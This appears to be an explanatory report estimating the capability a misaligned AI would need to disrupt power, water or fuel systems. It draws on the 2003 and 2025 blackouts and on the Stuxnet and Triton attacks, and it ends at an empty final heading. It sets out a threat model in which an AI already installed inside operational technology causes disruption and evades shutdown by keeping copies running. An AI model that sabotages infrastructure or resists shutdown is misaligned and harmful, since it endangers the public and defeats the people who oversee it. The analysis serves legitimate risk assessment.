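# How much capability a misaligned AI would need to disrupt critical infrastructure

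## How infrastructure is controlled and how disruption is measured

Critical infrastructure means the systems a society cannot do without for long, such as electricity, water, fuel and communications. Computers run much of the equipment in these systems, and both states and criminals have broken into such computers. Progress in AI may add another kind of intruder, a misaligned AI, which pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and would reject. The capability it would need to cut off these services to a city or a country depends partly on computer security and at least as much on engineering, because utilities have always had to keep supply going through storms, breakdowns and human error.

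### From the office network to the pump

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks that monitor and run physical equipment, as opposed to office IT. A 2023 guide to OT security from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes its basic unit, the control loop. In a town's water tank, for example, a sensor measures the water level and sends it to a controller, which compares it with a target, the "set point", and switches a pump on or off. The sensor then reports the new level, and the loop repeats. The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small rugged computer that directly operates equipment such as pumps, valves and breakers. People need to intervene only if the loop fails or they want a different water level.

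Engineers usually picture everything above the loop as a stack of layers called the Purdue model. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, joint guidance from the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC), describes the model. Level 0 is the sensors, valves and motors, and level 1 is the controllers. Level 2 is the operator screens and supervisory software that a person uses to watch a process and change its set points. Level 3 covers a whole site, including the archive of past measurements. Levels 4 and 5 are the company's business networks. An industrial control system is the set of controllers, screens and software that together run one physical process.

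An intruder in the office network can read email and steal files, but moving a valve is harder. Owners who follow NIST's advice segment their networks, separating them so that a break-in to one does not give access to the next. NIST recommends a buffer zone between the office and OT networks, with no direct traffic between them, and separate accounts for staff who work on both.

Skill at breaking into office networks only partly carries over to the computers past that boundary. They often run unusual operating systems, custom applications and proprietary communication protocols, and stay in service for 10 to 15 years or longer. Control engineers usually manage them, and NIST warns that treating their differences from IT as insignificant "can have disastrous consequences".

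An attacker can reach an operator screen without knowing what a command will do. Closing a valve may cut off a district's water or have no effect, depending on the pipes, tanks and reserves that supply it. Assante and Lee (2015) argued in *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* that an attack with significant physical effect requires intimate knowledge of the process, the engineering decisions behind it and the design of its safety system. Staff can also bypass computers they no longer trust by running the equipment by hand on site, and NIST advises owners to design plants that can step down from full automation to this kind of manual operation.

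These barriers are lower than they used to be. Early OT was isolated and ran on specialised hardware. Cheap standard networking has since replaced much of that hardware. Companies can now monitor their plants from the office or from home, but the systems have, in NIST's words, "significantly less isolation" from the outside world. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, describes the same shift over four decades, from mechanical to digital to connected controls. (Robert M. Lee, who also co-wrote the 2015 paper, heads Dragos, which sells OT security.) An intruder ought to face these layers, but the barriers actually in place vary from one utility to the next.

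### Why one failure rarely becomes a blackout

A power grid can fail as a whole within minutes. Grids store little electricity, so generators have to match demand from moment to moment. If generation falls short, the frequency of the alternating current drops below its normal value (60 cycles a second in North America), and a large deviation can damage turbines. Operators also cannot steer power through a network the way a valve steers water. When a line fails, its load shifts at once to the remaining lines.

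Grid operators plan for equipment failures. After a large blackout in 2003, the American and Canadian governments investigated, and the final report, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* (2004), calls planning for the unexpected the central principle of reliability. Operators apply this principle through the "N-1 criterion", which requires a grid with N components in service to keep working after it loses any one of them, including the most important generator or line. Under the North American rules of the time, operators then had at most 30 minutes to adjust the system so that it could survive the next-worst loss too. Around some big cities, they prepared for two losses at once.

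Under this criterion, losing one power station, even the largest, should not cause a blackout, so an attacker would need to do more than that. But the criterion is based on equipment failing at random, and an attacker would choose targets deliberately. NIST similarly cautions that the redundancy built into control systems may not be enough to withstand a malicious attack.

Two kinds of automatic device act when planning has not prevented a problem. On the power grid, protection devices disconnect lines or generators when electrical limits are exceeded. They work locally, without waiting for a control room, and can disconnect a faulty line in less than a tenth of a second. Refineries, chemical works and nuclear plants use safety systems, which are separate control systems whose only task is to shut a process down before it becomes dangerous. Each has its own sensors, logic and means of closing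 valves or stopping motors. Designers traditionally kept safety systems physically apart from the ordinary controls so that a failure in one would not disable the other, though NIST notes that some modern versions communicate with the control system or share a device with it.

Both interrupt service to protect equipment. Customers may lose power or fuel for a while, but the turbine or reactor vessel stays intact, and engineers can restart a machine far sooner than they can replace one.

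Protection can also spread an outage. When a car hits a power pole, the streets behind that pole lose power and the rest of the grid keeps running. In a cascade, each loss overloads or upsets what remains, so protection disconnects the next line or generator, and then the next. Spain and Portugal lost their mainland grids this way on 28 April 2025, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, the European grid operators' summary of the investigation. This can happen even when every device in the chain works as designed. The Task Force found that in 2003, backup relays responded to heavy load as if it were a distant fault and disconnected lines too fast for operators to intervene.

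Cascades do stop, partly because a disturbance weakens with distance. Dense networks of high-voltage lines absorb it better than sparse ones. The grid may also break into "islands", separate pieces that each have to balance their own generation and demand. An island with too little generation blacks out unless demand can be reduced enough by load shedding, which means automatically cutting off blocks of customers.

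### Restarting from nothing

Restarting a grid after a total blackout requires a procedure called a black start, because many power stations need electricity to start. ERCOT, the company that operates most of the Texas grid, describes the steps in its *Black Start Procedure* (2025). A few generators, under contract for the purpose, can start without outside power, typically by using a smaller diesel generator to start the large one. Each of these sends power to a neighbouring station so that it can start too. The two stations then energise some transmission lines and reconnect a limited number of customers, forming a small island of working grid. Operators expand several islands in parallel until they can join them.

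ERCOT estimates that restoring its whole region would take "multiple days to weeks". Many generators burn natural gas, and gas facilities need electricity, so ERCOT's plan includes a group responsible for getting power to the gas facilities that supply the black-start generators. ERCOT requires black-start generators to pass physical tests before it awards a contract, and it can test them again without warning.

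How long a blackout lasts therefore depends on how well the restart goes and whether the equipment is intact, as well as on how the blackout began. If the restart goes badly or equipment is damaged, a cascade that would have been a brief disruption could become a catastrophe.

### Expertise, access and time

What an attack demands of the attacker comes down to expertise, access and time.

Disrupting infrastructure takes two kinds of expertise that one person seldom has. Computer skill is the ability to get into networks and move through them unnoticed. Process knowledge is an understanding of what a plant's machines do, what they can tolerate, and how its operators will react. A team can excel at the first and lack the second. Similarly, an AI model's success at breaking into computers is poor evidence that it understands a particular pumping station.

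Access means the point an intruder has reached and what the intruder can do from there. A password for the office network and a login to an operator screen are both access, but they are several layers apart. An employee, a contractor or a piece of installed software may have access without breaking in.

Time includes both the preparation of an attack and the dwell time, the interval between an intruder's first access and the intrusion's discovery or effect. Attackers often need this time to gain process knowledge. Lee reports that one hacking group spent months mapping control loops across American infrastructure. A long dwell time also gives defenders a chance to notice the intruder, and that chance depends on whether they are monitoring their systems. According to Dragos, industrial organisations with comprehensive OT monitoring detected and contained ransomware in five days on average,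 against 42 days across the industry. Dragos sells such monitoring, and organisations that buy it may be better run in other ways, so the gap probably overstates the effect of monitoring alone.

### The size of a disruption

Headlines are a bad guide to how serious an incident was. Peterson (2026), in *Reducing OT Incident Impact Inflation*, blames his own profession, OT security, for giving the press stories that turn a water tank spill into a national scare. He proposes a public score for such incidents, modeled on the Richter scale. According to the blogger Seikrem, the score is calculated by multiplying severity, reach and duration.

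Most outages can be compared with a simpler number, person-hours without service, which is the number of people affected multiplied by the hours of outage. A town of 20,000 that loses its water for six hours has 120,000 person-hours without service. *Proposed Government Metric Impacted People Days* (Peterson, 2024) proposes a similar measure that counts days instead of hours. It gives the example of a cyberattack on a water supply in Erris, Ireland, that left 160 households without water for two days. Assuming three people per household, that is 960 people-days, or about 23,000 person-hours. Peterson's count is zero for attacks in which intruders reached a water system's controls but everyone still had drinking water.

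Disruptions can affect anything from a single site to a whole region, and the numbers used to measure them grow very fast as the affected area grows. The populations and durations below are invented.

| Disruption | Example | Person-hours without service |
|---|---|---|
| One site for hours | 2,000 people for 5 hours | 10,000 |
| A city for hours | 500,000 people for 6 hours | 3 million |
| A region for a day | 10 million people for 24 hours | 240 million |
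| A region for weeks | 10 million people for 3 weeks | about 5 billion |

The last row is about 500,000 times as large as the first. An intruder who causes a disruption the size of the first row has given very little evidence that they could cause one the size of the last, which would require a failure that spreads and then a recovery that stalls.

Person-hours don't distinguish a short outage that affects many people from a long one that affects few. A village of 500 people without water for ten days comes to 120,000 person-hours, the same as the town of 20,000 above, yet six hours without water is a nuisance and ten days is an emergency. The measure also leaves out wrecked equipment and counts an hour without power the same in a hospital as in a garage. Person-hour figures should therefore be accompanied by the duration of the outage and the damage done.

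### Misalignment and misuse

Misuse is when a person uses AI as a tool to cause harm they want, such as an attack on a water utility. A misaligned AI causes harm by pursuing an aim of its own, and nobody who built or deployed it wanted the result. A model can also cause harm through error, for example by misreading a sensor and recommending the wrong setting, without having any aim that conflicts with its owner's.

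Disrupting infrastructure may take the same skills whether a person misuses an AI or a misaligned AI acts on its own. A controller responds to a command in the same way whoever sends it, and in both cases the attacker needs to understand the physical process being controlled.

The clearest difference between an outside attacker and a misaligned AI is access. An outsider has to break in, while a misaligned AI may already be inside because the owner installed it. According to CISA and ASD's ACSC, the operational layers typically use narrow predictive models, for instance to spot a failing machine, while language models typically work in the business layers. The agencies advise that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology. Lee, however, describes early adopters putting AI into the control loop, and some companies exploring AI agents, which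 act on their own initiative, in battery, solar and wind farms. He worries that owners will come to depend on systems they cannot inspect, but he does not discuss misaligned aims. Each such installation also gives an AI access that an outsider would have to break in to get.

Motives differ too. A criminal wants money and a state usually wants leverage over an opponent, and either may be satisfied with much less than a regional blackout. A misaligned AI's goals are unknown, and it might have no use for a blackout, particularly since the computers it runs on need electricity. It is also hard to predict whether fear of retaliation would restrain an AI. A government that blacks out another country's cities risks a military response, and a criminal risks prison. An AI has no territory to bomb, but its developers can shut it down or retrain it. That threat works only if they can find every running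 copy and the AI's aims give it a reason to avoid being shut down.

Past incidents are a fair guide to the capability required if large attacks have been rare because they are difficult. But if people able to carry out such attacks have chosen not to, the task is easier than the record suggests. To distinguish these explanations, Peterson (2026), in *Solving the What Is the Threat to OT Systems Problem*, suggests counting the incidents that could have had severe consequences had the attacker possessed the skill and the intent. He would borrow the method from the oil industry, which ranks its safety events in four tiers. A high count would mean that access is already common and that attackers have lacked the knowledge or the will to use it.

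## Two blackouts without an attacker: Iberia in 2025 and North America in 2003

The power grid of Spain and Portugal collapsed on 28 April 2025, as did that of the north-eastern United States and Ontario on 14 August 2003. Neither grid was attacked, and each blackout affected at least 50 million people. Official investigators have reconstructed both in detail, so the two cases show what happens in a very large blackout. They also suggest the argument that if a grid can collapse by accident, bringing one down on purpose should not take much capability.

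### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

ENTSO-E gave the investigation to a panel of 49 people from grid operators and regulators. An Austrian and a Hungarian led the panel because the blackout had not affected their countries' grids. The panel published its *Final Report on the Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2026) eleven months after the blackout.

The day began normally, with solar and wind output following the usual spring pattern and Spain exporting about 5 gigawatts. A generating unit in the south had become unavailable the evening before. According to ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), a presentation of the panel's early findings, the Spanish grid operator used another unit overnight, checked the security of the system in the morning, and concluded that it needed no replacement for the rest of the day.

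The problem was voltage, roughly the pressure at which a grid delivers power. If voltage falls too low, supply can collapse, and if it rises too high, it can break through insulation. Operators control it with reactive power, the power in an alternating-current grid that moves back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing useful work. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Generators can do either, but shunt reactors, which are large coils that operators switch on and off, can only absorb it.

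Spanish voltages had varied more than usual since about 9:00, and more strongly after 10:30, though PAC World's *Spain/Portugal blackout* notes that they stayed within national limits. Just after noon the grid began to oscillate, with power and frequency swinging rhythmically between different parts of the European network. The panel traced a first episode, from 12:03 to 12:08, to power electronics in one area of southern Spain. A second, from 12:19 to 12:22, followed a familiar pattern in which the grids of whole regions of the continent swing against each other.

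Spanish and French operators followed an agreed procedure for oscillations. They switched lines back into service and cut Spain's exports, and the oscillations died down. But the lines now carried less power, and lightly loaded lines raise voltage. The operators had also switched off some shunt reactors when voltage dipped during the oscillations, and had not yet switched them back on.

At 12:32 the oscillations were gone and voltage was still in range. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026) summarises the panel's findings on the next 84 seconds.

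| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to climb at many points. Large solar and wind plants reduce output by about 500 megawatts (MW) and absorb less reactive power as they do so. |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer disconnects, and 355 MW of generation goes with it. |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants producing 727 MW disconnect. |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW of solar and wind starts to disconnect, across several provinces. |
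| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe. Automatic load shedding starts. |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect. The link to Morocco has already gone. |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France stops, and the whole system is dead. |

Each plant that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, so its loss pushed the voltage higher and set off the protection at the next plants. The blackout was complete 27 seconds after the first transformer tripped, too soon for control room operators to intervene. Load shedding worked as intended, but it was designed for a shortage of generation and could not lower the excessive voltage.

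Voltage in Spain was more than 10 per cent above its reference level for 16 seconds, but the final report explains that high voltage counts as a violation on Europe's official scale for grid incidents only after 30 seconds. The oscillations before and after noon did not cross any threshold on that scale either.

### The causes the panel found

The panel found no single cause. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), the slides that accompanied publication, sets out a tree of interacting factors, and most of them had been in place long before that Monday:

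- Spanish rules had solar and wind plants absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, so they did not respond when voltage rose.
- Some large conventional plants, which were supposed to respond, gave less support than the rules required, and the rules attached no financial penalty.
- Staff switched the shunt reactors by hand, which took longer than the event lasted.
- Spain allowed higher voltages than its neighbours, which left little room between normal operation and the point at which plants disconnect.
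- Protection at a number of plants disconnected them earlier than the rules allowed.
- Grid operators could neither see nor control small rooftop solar systems, many of which also dropped out.

The oscillations, the switched-off reactors and the sudden fall in solar and wind output just after 12:32 were particular to the day.

The panel simulated the event with more reactive power in reserve and found that the cascade could have been prevented. It also found that much more inertia, the steadying effect of heavy spinning generators, would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronised with the rest of the European grid, although a lack of inertia was a popular explanation for the blackout. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from a British energy research centre, says the conditions that day were "challenging but should not have been unexpected or unmanageable".

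Parties with a stake in the answer still disagree about how unlucky Spain was. The grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), blamed an accumulation of circumstances that went far beyond the single loss covered by the N-1 criterion. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by an American research institute, attributes less to chance. It describes years of voltage problems and more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning, and notes that Spain had scheduled fewer voltage-controlling plants for that day than for any other in 2025. Two Spanish power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for EPRI's review. The ENTSO-E panel declined to assign liability.

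T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026) reports that the panel could not establish why most of the plants in the first wave disconnected. The owners of some generators said they kept no record of such events, says Miguel de Simón Martín, an electrical engineer at the University of León, in Science Media Centre Spain's *Final blackout report by European operators* (2026). Even with these gaps, there is no sign of an attacker. The rise in voltage accounts for the collapse without one, and ENTSO-E's chair, Damián Cortinas, said in October 2025 that nothing in the findings pointed to a cyberattack, according to the Malaysian newspaper The Sun (2025).

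### The restart in Spain and Portugal

Power Magazine reports that more than 50 million people lost power, while UKERC reports nearly 60 million. The higher figure is close to the combined population of Spain and Portugal, although the blackout covered only the mainland.

Spain could draw power from its neighbours, and the first line from France was live again at 12:44, eleven minutes after the collapse. The link to Morocco followed at 13:04. Operators worked inwards from these connections while power stations with black-start equipment tried to build up separate islands of supply. Several of those attempts failed, and operators had to re-energise those areas from adjoining ones. Some black-start units were difficult to start, telephone systems failed at distribution companies and power stations, and uncontrollable solar output destabilised the small islands.

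Portugal began restoring power with two black-start stations. It had its first stable island at 16:11 and a second at 17:26, and reconnected to Spain at 18:36. Its transmission grid was fully restored at 00:22, just under 12 hours after the collapse. Spain's was restored at about 04:00, after 15 and a half hours. In some Spanish regions, the last customers waited 16 or 17 hours for power.

A recovery this fast implies that the protection that spread the blackout had also kept most of the equipment intact.

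The panel recommended automatic switching of shunt reactors, solar and wind plants that respond to voltage, and defence plans that cover overvoltage as well as shortages. For restarts, it recommended realistic black-start tests every three years and voice links that keep working for at least 24 hours without the public telephone network. The recommendations are voluntary, and ENTSO-E says the technology for all of them already exists.

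### North America, 14 August 2003

The American and Canadian blackout took hours to develop, and for most of that time people could have stopped it. The day was hot, but no hotter than usual for August. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force modelled the grid as it stood at 15:05, an hour before the collapse, and found that it could have survived any one of more than 800 possible failures.

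In between, the Ohio utility FirstEnergy had lost track of the state of its grid. At 13:31 a 597-MW generating unit in northern Ohio shut down. The grid was still secure, but with less margin. At about 14:14 FirstEnergy's alarm software stopped working, and by 14:54 both the server that ran it and the backup had failed. The company's computer staff knew the servers had failed and were trying to fix them. For more than an hour, nobody in the control room realised that the alarms had stopped, because the absence of alarms looked much like normal operation.

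Power lines sag as they heat up, and FirstEnergy had not kept the trees beneath its lines trimmed. Between 15:05 and 15:57, three of its high-voltage lines touched trees and disconnected, although the loads on its main lines were within their normal ratings. After the first line disconnected, the grid was no longer secure against another failure. The rules gave FirstEnergy 30 minutes to correct this, by cutting off some customers if necessary, but its operators did not know they had lost a line.

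A second organisation, MISO, should also have noticed the problem. It coordinated reliability across much of the Midwest and had software that estimated the state of the grid and tested what would happen if more equipment failed. An analyst had turned off the software's automatic schedule to fix an error, forgot to turn it back on, and went to lunch. When colleagues noticed that the schedule was off, the software still could not produce a result, because its data showed a failed line in southern Ohio as in service. It was fully working again at 16:04.

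By then FirstEnergy's lower-voltage lines were failing as well. At 16:05:57 another major line disconnected, and this time the failure spread beyond the company's area. In the decisive ten seconds, from 16:10:36 to 16:10:46, Ohio separated from Pennsylvania, western Pennsylvania from New York, and the north-east from the rest of the eastern grid. By 16:12 what remained had broken into isolated sections, some without power.

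The 2003 blackout cut power to about 50 million people in eight states and Ontario. It interrupted 61,800 MW of demand, only about a tenth of the load on the eastern North American grid. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. Estimates of the U.S. cost range from $4 billion to $10 billion.

The Task Force told the two governments that the blackout could have been prevented. It grouped the causes into four failings: FirstEnergy did not understand the weaknesses of its own system, did not know what was happening to it that afternoon, and did not control tree growth near its lines, and the regional coordinators did not give it effective help. Investigators counted seven breaches of the reliability rules. As in Spain, most of these problems had existed for a long time, and the Task Force wrote of "long-standing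 institutional failures and weaknesses".

### The argument from accident to attack

One can make a good case from these two events that grids are fragile. No storm or war preceded either of them. The first plants to disconnect in Spain were producing 355 MW, about a fourteenth of what the country was exporting at the time. In Ohio the immediate causes were trees and a software fault. The grid's own protection systems then made most of the disconnections. If such small failures can lead to blackouts this large, an attacker might need to cause only the first failure.

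The weakness in this argument is that the last event in a long chain is not the whole cause. Grids routinely lose plants and lines of that size without customers noticing. Ohio lost a larger unit at 13:31 and remained secure. Even severe disturbances usually stop short of collapse. On 24 July 2021 the Iberian grid lost its connection to the rest of Europe for about an hour. Some customers lost power, but *Final report on the power system separation of Iberia from Continental Europe* (2022), from ACER, the EU's agency of energy regulators, records no major damage to the system. In Britain, a disturbance in August 2019 cut off more than a million customers for nearly an hour but did not spread further. Keith Bell, quoted by UKERC, estimates that one or two major outages, meaning those that affect large regions or whole countries, occur worldwide each year. That is very few compared with the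 equipment failures that grids absorb every day. Small causes look powerful in blackout reports partly because similar failures that lead to nothing else don't get such reports.

The investigations better support the opposite view, which is that both blackouts needed many conditions to coincide, that nobody controlled those conditions, and that power came back quickly because the equipment was undamaged. However, this view overstates two things.

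A blackout that requires several conditions at once can look more improbable than it was. Suppose a collapse requires six conditions, and each is present on one day in ten, independently of the others. All six will be present on one day in a million. But if four of them are present every day, because they are written into the rules or because trees have been left untrimmed, all six will be present on one day in a hundred. These numbers are invented, but the investigators did find that most of the conditions were permanent. De Simón Martín reads the ENTSO-E findings as evidence of structural limits rather than an anomaly. In April 2026, Balkan Green Energy News reported that another ENTSO-E panel had also blamed overvoltage for a blackout in North Macedonia.

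It also makes recovery look faster than it was. "A day or so" is right for Spain and Portugal, but in 2003 recovery took about four days for some Americans and just over a week in parts of Ontario.

The two accidents are relevant to attacks because they show that a modern grid can fail as a whole, causing a nationwide blackout in minutes or less on an ordinary working day. They also show that automatic safeguards can work exactly as designed and still fail to contain a blackout if they were designed for a different kind of emergency.

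The two blackouts give no direct measure of the capability an attacker would need, because there was no attacker who needed expertise, access or time to prepare. A deliberate attack might still require some or all of these. The blackouts show that failures on this scale are possible, but not how much skill it would take to cause one deliberately. The rarity of accidental blackouts is also poor evidence that deliberate ones are hard, because it reflects only how often such failures happen by chance.

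The investigations offer some indirect evidence about how much process knowledge an attacker would need. The Spanish operator had the control room, live measurements and years of experience with its own grid. Its agreed response to the oscillations worked, but it also helped cause a collapse that no one there foresaw. The ENTSO-E panel then worked for ten months with far more data than any outsider would have, and still could not explain many of the early disconnections. To cause such a blackout reliably, an attacker would have to predict events that these experts struggled to explain afterwards. This suggests that producing a particular result at a particular time would require a very high level of process knowledge.

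The difficulty of predicting a cascade limits how dependable an attack that relies on one could be, but it is less reassuring about anyone who doesn't need a dependable result. A person or an AI system that interferes with a grid carelessly or by mistake can contribute to a cascade without understanding it, as FirstEnergy's staff and MISO's analyst did in 2003. Because the outcome is hard to predict, a clumsy intervention could also go much further than whoever made it expected.

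These recovery times are only a partial guide to recovery from a deliberate attack. In Spain and Portugal the equipment was intact, two neighbouring grids could help within the hour, and nobody was interfering with the restart. Even so, several restart attempts failed. Fifteen and a half hours is therefore close to the best that could be expected after a total blackout on that scale. An outage of weeks would require either extensive damage to equipment or continued interference during the restart, and Iberia had neither.

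## Stuxnet and Triton: attacks built for a single plant

Stuxnet and Triton are the two best-documented attempts to use computer access to cause damage or danger at a single plant. Stuxnet was malicious software (malware) that sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz until it was discovered in 2010. Triton was malware that intruders installed in 2017 on the safety system of a Saudi refinery and petrochemical complex. No household is reported to have lost power, water or fuel in either case, so both count as zero person-hours without service. They are relevant here because of the preparation behind them, about which investigators have published a good deal.

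### The work behind Stuxnet

In 2012 the journalist David Sanger reported in the New York Times that the United States and Israel had built Stuxnet together. K1 Project's *Cyber-warfare slows down Iran's nuclear program*, a Columbia University summary of his reporting, dates the programme's start to 2006 and names the US National Security Agency and Israel's Unit 8200 as the partners. The two countries wanted to prevent Iran from enriching uranium to weapons grade, or at least delay it.

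Estimates of how many people built Stuxnet depend on which work is counted. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier*, based on the security company Symantec's analysis of the code, estimates that a core team of five to ten people developed it over six months. The security writer Bruce Schneier gives eight to ten people for the same period, and adds that there must also have been a laboratory. Ralph Langner, a German specialist in control systems, examined the parts of the code that dealt with the plant's machinery and concluded that separate groups had written them, at least six people in all, each with years of experience in a particular field. He thought their background was in engineering and materials science, and that hacking skills "wouldn't have helped them a bit".

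The high end of Symantec's estimate is five person-years, which is less than three weeks of work for a company with a hundred programmers. But Symantec left out quality assurance and management, and an estimate based on code reflects little of the work of learning how Natanz was built.

Later discoveries also lengthened the timetable. In 2013 Symantec found an earlier version that may have been in development by November 2005, according to Engadget's *Symantec* (2013). De Tomas Colatin's case file *Stuxnet (2010)* cites 2019 research that points to a fourth development team. In 2026 the security company SentinelOne described a separate sabotage tool from 2005 that falsified the results of high-precision calculations. SecurityWeek's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware 'Fast16' Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions* mentions evidence that it too was American, and *Researchers find malware that may have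 aimed to slow down Iran's nuclear program* (Fountain, 2026) names Iran's nuclear programme as the likely target. Nobody has shown that the same people made both tools, but if the dates are right, the sabotage effort was about five years old when outsiders first noticed it, and "six months" describes only one stretch of programming.

Kim Zetter, a journalist who wrote a book on Stuxnet, told a congressional hearing in July 2025 what the attackers had needed to know (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Fully Operational*, 2026). They had to understand the control software at Natanz, the parts and materials of the centrifuges, the behaviour of uranium gas and the enrichment process, so that they could predict how interfering with one would affect the rest. They then built centrifuges of the same design and materials as Iran's, connected them in a makeshift test plant, and tried the attack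 there. Langner had assumed that their testing was "fairly basic" and that they had no chance to test at Natanz itself. He seems to have been wrong about how basic the testing was. He is probably still right that they couldn't test at Natanz, in which case even a state with a replica had to guess at some of the conditions there.

Access was difficult too. Natanz had no connection to the internet, and Zetter told the committee that an insider had to carry the code in. The code probably first infected systems there in late 2007 and went undetected for nearly three years. To avoid suspicion, the attackers aimed for small, repeated losses rather than a single catastrophe. They wanted to slow enrichment and buy time for diplomacy. Iran's engineers knew that something was wrong with their centrifuges but could not find the cause. The code was discovered only after the attackers made a later version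 spread too aggressively and it reached computers far from Natanz. It did no damage there because the attackers had written it to act only on the equipment at Natanz.

### What Stuxnet achieved

The most commonly quoted figure is that Stuxnet destroyed 1,000 centrifuges, about one in nine of the roughly 8,700 then installed. The evidence for this is indirect. International inspectors had cameras outside the centrifuge halls, and Zetter (2011) reported that they were stunned by the number of machines workers were carrying out. But centrifuges at Natanz also broke without sabotage. Iran normally replaced up to 10 per cent of them a year, some 800 machines, or nearly 70 a month. Footage of a broken centrifuge does not show whether malware or poor material broke it, so any estimate of Stuxnet's share depends on how far the losses exceeded the usual rate.

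Whether breaking 1,000 centrifuges would count as a success depends on the attackers' aim. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, a December 2010 analysis by the Institute for Science and International Security, says the attack failed if it was meant to destroy every centrifuge in the plant, but may have succeeded for a while if it was meant to break a limited number and stay hidden.

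Estimates of the delay to Iran's programme differ even more. Sanger reported that officials in the Obama administration put it at 18 months to two years. *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (Barzashka, 2013) reviewed the enrichment data and called the evidence of any impact "circumstantial and inconclusive". In Barzashka's view, the 2009 version was neither very effective nor well timed, and may on balance have helped Tehran. Cato Institute's *Cyberwar on Iran Won't Work. Here's Why* notes that Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, and quotes the political scientist Jon Lindsay, who says Stuxnet caused "only a temporary slow-down" at best.

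The stockpile might have grown faster without the sabotage, but its growth rules out lasting damage to the programme. Iran recovered by replacing broken centrifuges, as it already did every month. Rebecca Slayton concludes in a policy brief for the Belfer Center that Stuxnet probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran.

### Triton and the two shutdowns

Petro Rabigh covers 3,000 acres of Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast and makes more than five million tons of petrochemicals a year, along with petrol and kerosene. In March 2019, E&E News published the fullest account of the intrusion there, based on unpublished documents and interviews.

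On a Saturday in June 2017, a safety controller shut down part of the complex for no obvious reason. Specialists from its manufacturer, Schneider Electric, tested it on site and in their laboratory and found nothing very unusual. The plant restarted. At 7:43 in the evening on 4 August, two emergency shutdown systems activated at the same time, and again the engineers in the control room could see nothing wrong on their screens or in the plant. Engineers then searched more widely and found unexplained traffic between the office and operational networks. A team from Saudi Aramco, a part-owner of the complex, later found Triton on the safety equipment.

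The intruders apparently had not meant to shut anything down. E&E News's sources believed that they wanted to keep hidden control of the safety system and wait. But their software contained a fault, and the safety controllers shut the process down, as they are supposed to when they fail. U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* gives the same explanation, and U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Targets Sanctions Evasion Networks and Russian Technology Companies Enabling Putin's War* (2022) adds that the August shutdown kept the malware from ever working in full. The fault exposed the attackers, although nobody recognised an attack until the plant had safely shut down twice.

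Petro Rabigh stayed down for more than a week. Investigators could no longer trust any of its systems, and the intruders fought to keep their access while the company tried to lock them out. No source reports damaged equipment or injuries. Julian Gutmanis, who led the Aramco investigation, named a release of toxic gas and an explosion as the worst case. But disabling a safety system does not cause an accident unless someone also pushes the process into a dangerous state. Zetter presumes that the attackers intended this second step, but noted that no accompanying attack took place.

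Published accounts disagree about how long the intruders had been inside the plant's systems. The prosecutors' charges cover May to September 2017. Purdue cyberTAP's *The Triton Malware Attack* dates their entry to 2014. The security company FireEye, which cleaned up the plant's network, found signs that the group had been operating since as early as 2014, according to Computer Weekly's *Triton industrial malware group still active, researchers warn*. That finding concerns the age of the group's tools, and the claim of three years inside Petro Rabigh may be a misreading of it.

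There is firmer evidence of a long stay at a second, unnamed victim, which FireEye disclosed in April 2019. Motherboard reported that the group had spent almost a year in that organisation's networks before it reached the computer from which engineers manage the safety system. After that, the intruders put most of their effort into refining their tool for that system. They also had a foothold in the ordinary control system, but they did not use it to study how the plant ran. That omission is strange for a group about to cause an accident, and would make more sense for one still trying to get its tool to work.

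### Who made Triton, and with what support

Suspicion first fell on Iran, which is a rival of Saudi Arabia and whose hackers had also probed Petro Rabigh's networks. In October 2018 FireEye instead named a Russian state institute, the Central Scientific Research Institute of Chemistry and Mechanics in Moscow. Its report cited, among other evidence, that someone had used an internet address registered to the institute to follow news coverage of Triton. FireEye had high confidence that the institute was involved in the intrusion but said it had no specific proof of who had written the malware.

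The US Treasury went further in October 2020, when it sanctioned the institute and said outright that the institute had built the tool. In June 2021 a grand jury indicted Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer there, and prosecutors made the charges public in March 2022. A week later the Treasury sanctioned Gladkikh, as well as the institute's director and his deputy, and said that the two managers worked directly with representatives of the Russian defence ministry. The indictment does not name the refinery, but Hart Energy's *Russian Agents Charged with Targeting US Nuclear Plant, Saudi Oil Refinery* notes that the British government placed it in Saudi Arabia.

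An indictment is an allegation, and the official findings may not be fully independent of FireEye's, but the sources describe the attackers consistently. According to the Treasury, Gladkikh researched industrial control systems and had long experience of breaking into networks, so the institute had expertise in both. FireEye thought that entire teams there might have taken part. An executive at Schneider Electric said the attackers had "unlimited resources", though a company whose product has just been compromised has some reason to describe its attackers as formidable.

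Nobody has explained the motive convincingly. Russia and Saudi Arabia were on good terms in 2017, and some observers suspected that the attackers were using Petro Rabigh to practise for their real targets. Prosecutors say that in 2018 the same conspirators researched similar refineries in the United States and tried and failed to hack the company that owned them.

### The price of process knowledge and rehearsal

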